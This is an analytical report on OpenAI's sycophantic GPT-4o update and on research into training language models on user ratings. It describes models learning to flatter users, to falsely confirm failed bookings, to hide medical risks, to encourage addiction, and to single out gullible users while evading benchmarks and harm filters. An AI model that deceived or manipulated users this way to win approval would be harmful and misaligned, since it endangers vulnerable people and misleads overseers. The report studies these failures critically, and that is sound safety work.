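OpenAI expressed more confidence in some parts of its explanation than in others. It stated as fact that it had added the thumbs signal and that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. It said it believed the changes had weakened the primary signal, that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

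Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the update gives the weight of the new signal, the number of ratings behind it, or the size of the increase in sycophancy, and neither explains what the primary signal measured. The most useful missing evidence is an ablation, in which OpenAI would repeat the training without one of the changes and see how much of the sycophancy disappeared. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused most of the increase or only a little of it. People inside the company seem to have reached a firmer conclusion. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examining the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

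But the thumbs signal can't be the whole explanation, because the version OpenAI went back to, released in late March, was already sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. In its first account, OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which was true compared with the version it replaced.

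Users' preferences had also influenced GPT-4o long before April. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposted a Wall Street Journal report on a method that OpenAI staff called local user preference optimization. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model to produce the kind of answer they picked. People who worked on GPT-4o told the newspaper that versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But these versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, and greatly increased daily use of ChatGPT. Some staff warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

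The April update added a second kind of user feedback to a model that had already learned from users' comparisons. Those comparisons are a plausible cause of the flattery in the March version, but OpenAI has published no experiment isolating their effect either.

### Why the release tests didn't stop it

Before an update reached the A/B test, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities and behaviour, asked experienced staff to try the model, and checked its safety. The safety checks that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users trying to do direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers about topics such as suicide and health, but it had no release test for whether a model agreed too readily with ordinary users. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its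 rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, in the A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise.

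Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the specific problem before the update went out, which makes the decision to release it harder to excuse.

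OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, although a few members of staff disliked its tone. There was a reasonable case for this, since the preference of the larger group, the users, arguably should prevail on a matter of taste. But the staff suspected that the model was pleasing people too much. The user test could not settle that question, because users would be expected to like the model if the staff were right.

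The A/B test also did little to check the training, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Any flaw that users rewarded during training would probably look like an improvement in the test. Including more users, or hiring more testers of the same kind, would only have measured the preference for flattery more precisely.

### Complaints as an alarm

Users, whose ratings had helped cause the flattery, then exposed it by posting examples on X and Reddit. They also tried to provoke worse ones. OpenAI monitored these reactions and its usage data over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update.

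Complaints may have worked better than ratings partly because a compliment is hard to judge on its own. Someone told that their business idea is brilliant may believe it until they see that ChatGPT has said much the same about a soggy cereal cafe. Each rating concerned a single reply, but people comparing replies in public could see a pattern across conversations. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which would also help explain why users tired of the flattery.

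The average user may still have preferred the update, despite the complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complainers as OpenAI's "most vocal" users, and the company did not publish how ratings changed once everyone had the new version. Even if the average user did prefer it, OpenAI was right to withdraw it, because a model that encourages impulsive decisions is bad for people.

People who came to harm were much less likely to report a problem. In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders had received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. In usage data, they would have looked like satisfied customers. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI was not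 yet searching conversations for signs of distress when the problems began.

These cases show a serious gap in using complaints as a safety system, because a person who believes a chatbot's flattery has no reason to report it. They can't show how much harm the April update did, since it was available for only a few days, while the conversations lasted months and involved other versions. They also can't show how many of the people would have become ill anyway, which doctors and OpenAI still dispute.

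### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported since

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, take its testers' impressions more seriously, let some users try new versions early, and explain updates more openly. In its first account, it said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

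OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with GPT-5 on 7 August, describes tests that scored responses for sycophancy, and says the company used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. OpenAI doesn't define the scale, and a model trained to lower a score should do well on a similar test, so the results from real conversations are more useful. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Those figures are relative, so they don't show how often either model flattered people.

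OpenAI still used user feedback in GPT-5. It continuously trained the system's router, a program that decides which of several models should answer a message, on signals that included users' preferences, their decisions to switch models, and measured correctness. Errors in the user feedback could make the router choose the wrong model, but they wouldn't directly train a model to flatter users.

In October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI expanded its standard pre-release safety tests to cover emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot) and replies to people showing signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, reports results for GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational. On difficult test conversations about mental health and emotional reliance,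 the model did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 but better than the August version. In early A/B tests it seemed slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but neither difference was certain.

OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating. This was an improvement on April, when the company had no such measurements to consider. But the promise to block releases over bad behaviour means little until OpenAI says how much worse a model has to get, which the addendum does not specify.

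OpenAI has not explained how it measures long-term satisfaction or how much weight it gives it in training. The closest measure in its public statements is whether people come back, which a spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries was a sign that ChatGPT was useful enough to return to. But HH had also done well on daily return visits, so a company that used return visits instead of thumbs ratings would have chosen the same version, at least if it measured them only over the length of an A/B test.

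Frequent use can also be a bad sign, so not every return visit should count as a success. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

Commercial pressure made these measures more important. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In early December, according to the report that Low reposted, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. The company said that it had adjusted its training to keep user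 feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and safety testing, which may be true, but it again published no weights.

In its January announcement of GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that requests from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leading to changes in personality, better help with creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also trained on those people's ratings. It made GPT-5.1 warmer partly at users' request, and the warmer model did slightly worse on emotional reliance. The added warmth may have contributed to that result, but OpenAI has not shown that it did.

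### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The next day, Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the removal was the biggest complaint among users on Reddit. Many described the new model as cold, and some said they had lost a friend. By Sunday 10 August, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI restored it for paying users.

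Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October. They found the newer one, GPT-5, better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The model the campaigners wanted back was therefore probably worse for some vulnerable people.

Users had various reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o besides enjoying its flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had spent a long time learning how to get good results from GPT-4o and lost the benefit of that effort without warning. Others objected mainly to having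 no choice, especially when they were paying.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. A language model sorted them into categories Wu defined. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% mentioned users' rights or fair treatment. A post could count in two categories. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign more narrowly, as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Grief was clearly part of it, but it doesn't explain the complaints about broken workflows or about a paid service changing without notice.

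The campaign was also small. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, with an average of nearly ten posts each. In January 2026, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that means 0.1% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, it is about 800,000 people, and the accounts in Wu's study would be less than 1% of them. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people would have liked the model, because OpenAI offered it only to subscribers, who had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

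OpenAI never fully met the campaigners' demands, even while GPT-4o was available. On 27 September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Those conversations mattered most to many campaigners. In late October, Altman said at a public Q&A that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

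OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the decision on 29 January. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that others were making their own substitutes. OpenAI still offered some versions of GPT-4o to software developers, but on 17 February it withdrew the one that had tracked the model used in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version that remained available dated from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025.

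OpenAI publicly cited low use and better successors as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima, that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. If this was an important reason, OpenAI should have said so publicly, so that users who had spent months arguing that the model helped them could respond to that concern.

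Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt. But the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. These accounts can't show whether the model did more good than harm overall, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same people with a different model. OpenAI had far more data on this than anyone else, but its announcement included none.

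The campaign is also hard to use as evidence of what people value, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences, and months of conversation with it had then shaped those preferences. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers attachment to a model a safety concern in itself, since it can lead people to oppose the model's removal. People also become attached to doctors, teachers and friends who are good for them, so attachment alone doesn't show that the campaigners were wrong about their own lives. But the strength of their feeling couldn't establish whether the model was safe, and neither could the thumbs-up ratings in April.

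## Training on simulated users who can be manipulated

About six months before OpenAI's April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Some of these users were gameable, meaning that the model could win their approval by harmful means, such as deceiving them or encouraging a dangerous wish, and it learned to do so. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them harmfully while still treating the rest well.

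### Learning from single labels

Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method designed for single answers labelled good or bad. The method, introduced in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

For each labelled answer, KTO measures how much more or less likely the answer has become since training began:

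r = log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

It compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. With good and bad labels weighted equally, the answer then has the value

v = σ(β × (r − z)) if the label is good, or σ(β × (z − r)) if the label is bad

and training adjusts the model to make these values as high as possible. Good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. The reference point discourages crude changes, because a model that shifts all its answers in order to raise one of them raises z as well as r.

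The gains also shrink as training goes on. With β at 0.1, a good answer has a value of 0.73 when r is 10 above the reference point, 0.88 at 20 and 0.98 at 40, so KTO soon stops pushing an answer that the model has already learned. A good label also has little effect on an answer to which the model now assigns a very low probability. That helps if the user pressed the wrong button, but KTO can also ignore a correct label that is hard to learn from.

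Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It did at least as well as a leading method that learns from pairs. With one model, KTO still did better than that method after they discarded 90% of the good examples. A company with many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but few comparisons can therefore train on the ratings directly.

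### The loop and the four settings

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for the conversations. Llama replied, and a model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained Llama on those labels with KTO, and had the new version talk to new simulated users. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. GPT-4o-mini judged how harmful the replies were, but its judgements were not used in this basic training.

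At first, all the simulated users could be manipulated. In therapy-style conversations, they described problems such as gambling, drug use or violent anger, and gave high ratings to replies that supported what they were tempted to do, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. One user was a chef who had overdosed and then promised his wife he would stay clean. When he asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, the chatbot told him it was a great idea. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to sell medicine from the pharmacy was clever, and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

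In booking help, the chatbot tried to reserve a table, room, flight or ticket, and the booking tool always failed. Only the chatbot could see the error message, and users tended to give low ratings when it reported the failure. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should go, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. In one case, the chatbot cheerfully confirmed a couple's anniversary dinner even though it had just been instructed not to give false information after an error.

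In the third setting, undecided users asked for advice on a risky act, such as trying gambling or skipping medication. A model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the reply. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. It told an organ transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug was unlikely to matter much, and the patient skipped the dose and reported feeling free.

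Simulated users with liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views asked for the chatbot's opinion on political questions, in wording that hinted at their own. Llama often agreed with users even before training, and afterwards it agreed with the most extreme views. When one user suggested that political change sometimes requires violence, Llama praised Stalin.

Before training, Llama almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky acts. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, 100% of conversations with gameable users eventually became harmful. Williams and colleagues had not expected this, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces very harmful ones. Small differences between mild replies were apparently enough to start the escalation.

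The ratings were misleading for different reasons in different settings. When the booking failed, a false confirmation looked the same as a real one, and the couple would find out only at the restaurant, long after they had given their rating. The transplant patient felt better that day, but any damage to the organ would come later. Collecting ratings later would help in both cases, but much less with political flattery, because someone who enjoys being told they are right may go on enjoying it for years.

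### Two users in a hundred

Some people don't want a therapist to approve of their addiction, so Williams and colleagues next mixed gameable users with users who rated honest, supportive advice highly. Each therapy conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

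Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful replies, and it behaved with the other 98% much as it had before training. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. Both sent the same message, and only the character traits in the notes differed. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his anger. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should yell at them more often.

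The model can learn one policy for gameable users and another for everyone else, even though the others make up 98% of users, because the notes about each user are part of the prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when people disagree about the same prompt, KTO favours the majority's answer, provided that good and bad labels have equal weight. Among conversations with notes describing a gullible user, the gameable users are the majority. Personalisation, which some researchers propose to handle disagreement between users, relies on the same ability to tell people apart.

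The harm to gameable users hardly depended on how rare they were. In a blog post about the study, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. This is worrying for companies with many users. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If 2% of them were gameable, that would be 10 million people. Even one in 10,000 would be 50,000, though only those who rated answers would contribute labels.

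Reviewers of the study pointed out that notes calling a user gullible make the targeting rather easy. For the version published at a conference in 2025, Williams and colleagues tried other ways of distinguishing the two groups. When the notes instead showed that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to treat them differently even faster. It also learned to do so when there were no notes and the only clues were in the users' messages.

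The model targeted gameable users less accurately when the clues were subtle, or when the opening messages were identical and it had to rely on the user's second message. In those cases, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of its conversations with other users. Half of the users in these extra tests were gameable. If only 2% were gameable and there were no good clues, a model that encouraged everyone's worst ideas would displease 49 people for each one it pleased, so training would do little to reinforce that behavior. The result for 2% therefore depends on the model having useful information about its users, which a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations often would have.

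### Why ordinary checks would miss it

Suppose the harm occurs in 2% of a chatbot's conversations, and the company reads a random sample of them. The chance that a sample of 100 contains no harmful conversation is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The company would need to read 149 conversations to get the risk of missing the harm below 5%, and 228 to get it below 1%. If the harm occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100 misses it about 90% of the time.

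Those figures depend on the reader recognising harm on sight. A typical sample of 100 conversations would contain two bad ones, which could easily pass for ordinary mistakes. The company would have to read many more conversations before it noticed that the mistakes all affected the same kind of person.

A benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) that contains no gameable users will miss the problem, however many prompts it has. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. One sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The other measures how much a user's stated attitude to a poem, argument or maths solution changes how much the model praises it. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 responses is toxic. Lower scores are better on all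 three.

| Model | Sycophancy (answers) | Sycophancy (praise) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on a risky act | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

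The model that targeted 2% of users and the one that talked people into risky acts both scored slightly better on the benchmarks than the original, and the booking chatbot's scores did not change. The benchmarks don't test for anything like the bad habits these models learned, which spread beyond the exact situations in training. The model trained on risky advice, for example, also told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

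An obvious improvement is to add a description of a gullible user to every benchmark prompt. When a reader of the blog post suggested something similar, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would get much worse. The researcher also thought that a company could afford to run such tests regularly on the notes it keeps about its users, and that this would catch some of the harm but probably not all of it. The company would also have to know which descriptions to try, and it might think of gullibility but probably wouldn't think to test a user described as liking red.

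Williams and colleagues also had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. When the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, it concluded that the doctors were wrong. Sometimes it wrote out an explicit plan to keep quiet about the dangers, which anyone reading the reasoning would have noticed. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, and the reasoning for independent users contained nothing suspicious.

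### The remedies they tried

Companies usually include safety examples in this kind of training, so Williams and colleagues mixed in two public datasets of people's judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Even when these datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy talk. But the benchmark scores improved a lot (see table), so a company relying on them would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

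They then used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles, and a five-point harm scale on which the filter rejected anything above 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

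In therapy talk and political questions, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them. It was training only on borderline conversations that the filter had accepted. Among those, slightly more harmful replies got higher ratings, so the model kept becoming more harmful. In therapy talk, the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation, which a developer watching the rejection rate would notice. But if only 2% of users could be manipulated and the model behaved well with everyone else, the rate might rise only to about 2%.

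Given this result, removing every harmful example from feedback data may not be enough if users consistently prefer the remaining examples that lean towards harm. The filter might be more useful after training, to block bad replies before users see them, since the therapy and political conversations that passed it were much less harmful than average.

Filtering worked worst in booking help. The researchers had told the filter that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. Filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. When someone wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and had mentioned being unsure about subtitles, the chatbot said that watching several subtitled films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The filter accepted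 this advice because it was reasonable on its own. It was deceptive only because the chatbot did not mention the failed booking.

The user was arguably better off with the lie in at least one respect, because someone with a false confirmation finds out at the door, while someone who has decided against the festival may never learn that anything went wrong. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole. As long as users' ratings reward manipulation, removing one form of it may only lead to another that is harder to see.

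An audience member asked whether developers could train a model to identify users who can be manipulated and exclude their feedback. Carroll thought this might be possible, because the trained model could sometimes explain which traits made a user vulnerable. Excluding that feedback would remove the reward for exploiting these users, but it would also let a company decide whose approval counted and leave out the people with the most to lose from a bad answer.

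### How much simulated users can show

The most serious objection to the study is that no real person took part. A language model playing a gullible user rewards what its instructions tell it to reward, so the experiment can't show how many real users behave this way. Williams and colleagues accept this, but reply that their argument needs only a small minority of such users, and that people have well-known reasons to reward bad answers. People like agreement, judge answers before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Testing the idea properly would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage someone's addiction, which would be expensive and hard to justify.

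The reply is partly convincing, since one person in fifty plausibly does sometimes reward a chatbot for approving of a bad idea. But the simulated gameable users did this every time, and real people are less consistent. For example, someone who wants permission to gamble may be grateful for a warning a couple of days later. Inconsistent ratings would weaken the training signal, perhaps a great deal, and the study doesn't test how much inconsistency would prevent the targeting.

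Some of the settings are also unrealistic. No company would keep a booking tool that always failed, and risky acts don't reliably turn out well. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show what could happen in plausible situations, not estimate how often it does. This objection is fairly weak for the booking setting, because tools do sometimes fail and users often can't tell. It is stronger for the advice setting, because the researchers built in the good experience that caused bad advice to be rewarded.

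Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024. The researchers found the same kind of harm in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and got similar but slower results with a different training method. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. A more capable model should also be better at inferring what kind of person it is talking to. But the leading companies use much more safety training than this study did, and they combine user ratings with other reward signals, as Meta did with hearts. The study provides little evidence about whether these measures would offset the more effective manipulation.

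As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing annotators that wrong answers were right. They argue that annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. The study supports their point about deception in booking help, where the person giving the rating can't check the facts, but it doesn't show that a model would single out vulnerable people.

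They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things had happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. Such training may have contributed, but companion apps probably attract more lonely and troubled people to begin with. The April update to ChatGPT used real users' ratings, but it flattered users in general, not just vulnerable ones.

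### What happens when the model can't tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would still target people if it couldn't see what they wanted. They used the simulated users from *RLVER* (2025), which trained a small model to be more empathetic by using the users' emotion scores as its reward. Of those users, 24.6% secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and varied this share from 0% to 50%.

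They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that half of them were. The original model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong, and named no fault of theirs. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of training users who sought validation. It did not rise when the training included no such users.

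The model more readily excused both people who were at fault and people who had done nothing wrong, and it still distinguished the two groups about as well as before. Among people who were at fault, the rate of wrongful reassurance rose almost as much for those who had asked the model to tell them if they were at fault (11 points) as for those who hadn't (13 points).

When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, the result was close to the earlier one. The model reassured at least 96% of the people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Whether training on a mixed group of users produces targeting or general leniency therefore seems to depend largely on whether the model can tell what each user wants. If the same trend holds for small shares, validation-seekers who make up 2% of users would raise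 wrongful reassurance by less than 1 point for everyone when their wishes are hidden, but would bear nearly all of the harm themselves when their wishes are visible.

This makes memory features a safety issue as well as a privacy issue. Notes about users help a chatbot give better answers, but if the company also trains on those users' ratings, the notes help the model learn which users it can please with bad answers.

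Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy again failed to detect the change. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report the mix of users in their training and test how models respond to people who are at fault separately from people who are not. They also tried penalizing excessive reassurance, but they don't recommend it because the results varied too much between runs. Their evidence has some of the same limits as the earlier study's, since they used simulated users and small models, and language models labelled most of the replies. Two people checked 150 of the replies and mostly agreed with the labels.

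Other studies test newer models for manipulation without training them on feedback. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5.4, but uses GPT-4o to play the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used real participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and measured changes in their beliefs and decisions about public policy, finance and health. Such tests can show whether a model is able to manipulate people, but not whether training on users' thumbs-up ratings led it to do so.

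Real users can also exploit this kind of training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback, from people with no special access, can make a model repeat false information to others. This supports the view that a small group can influence what a model learns, although here the group is attacking other users rather than being the victim.

A company could test for targeting by taking past conversations with people who showed signs of addiction, delusion or dependence on the chatbot, generating new replies with the model from before and after training on user ratings, and having experts compare them. This would put no one at risk, because users would never see the new replies. OpenAI already has much of what it would need to do this from its mental health tests.

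## Learning from the corrections users type

In the experiments with simulated users, the model learned only from ratings. Real users also write what they want changed, and these corrections clearly help a model fix the answer a user complained about. Researchers disagree about how much the corrections help in training. So far, models trained with them have improved only modestly more than models given similar training without them, and the added benefit relates much more to the quality of answers than to society's values.

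### What users type after an answer

Most of this research draws on *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of 1,039,785 conversations with ChatGPT. Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who let them publish the conversations. Nobody needed an account, so the data identifies people only by 204,736 scrambled internet addresses.

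In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests later in a conversation. Another 26.5% were repeat requests with some feedback, and 4.8% were repeat requests without any. Only 1.25% were praise, probably because satisfied users tend to leave. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were repeat requests with feedback.

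That category includes more than corrections. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional culture, then asks how its different social classes see the custom. The second question may just show interest. Outright corrections must therefore make up less than 26.5% of messages.

Many bad answers also draw no correction. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations. The model found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. This is partly because most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user never responded to the answer. But even in longer conversations, users gave no overt sign of half of the failures. Training on corrections can therefore teach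 a model only about mistakes that users notice and mention.

Praise is unreliable as well as rare. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused.

Users can also thank a system after a failure they can't see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed happy with. In customer-service tasks where the customer couldn't check whether the work had been done, 80% of the attempts the models learned from were failures that the customer had thanked them for. The system had interpreted the thanks correctly, but the customers didn't know the attempts had failed.

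### Revising an answer or starting again

Because praise was a poor guide, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini improve answers that users had complained about. It either revised the old answer using the complaint, or answered the original request afresh without seeing the old answer or the complaint. GPT-4o-mini was better than most of the models that had written the old answers, so both methods were likely to improve on them. The fresh answers show how much of the improvement came from the better model alone.

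A reward model then compared the two new answers. Even when given the complaint, it rated the revision higher in only 44% of the WildChat cases and 48% of the cases in a second dataset, from a site where people compare models. When given only the original request, it rated the revision higher in 9% and 19% of cases, respectively.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 of these new answers. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench after training on revisions and 6.38 after training on fresh answers to the same requests. On WildBench, it scored 23.4 with revisions and 28.0 with fresh answers, compared with 26.0 before this training. Mistral improved on WildBench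 with both kinds of answer, but much less with revisions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, and that a model follows such instructions less closely once it learns to guess at unspoken wishes. For example, a model that has learned from many complaints about missing detail might write a page when asked for three sentences.

Some of the noise may have come from the method rather than the users. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints. In a test on conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A better detector might have produced better training data.

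### Training with a description of the user

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to make use of personal wishes instead of treating them as noise. They kept the WildChat users' messages but had a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write new replies, so that they wouldn't be training on ChatGPT's output. Where a user had asked for a change, Llama revised its reply accordingly. Each revision and the reply it replaced formed a training pair, with the revision as the preferred answer. (The users had been responding to ChatGPT's replies, so some of their complaints may not have fitted Llama's.)

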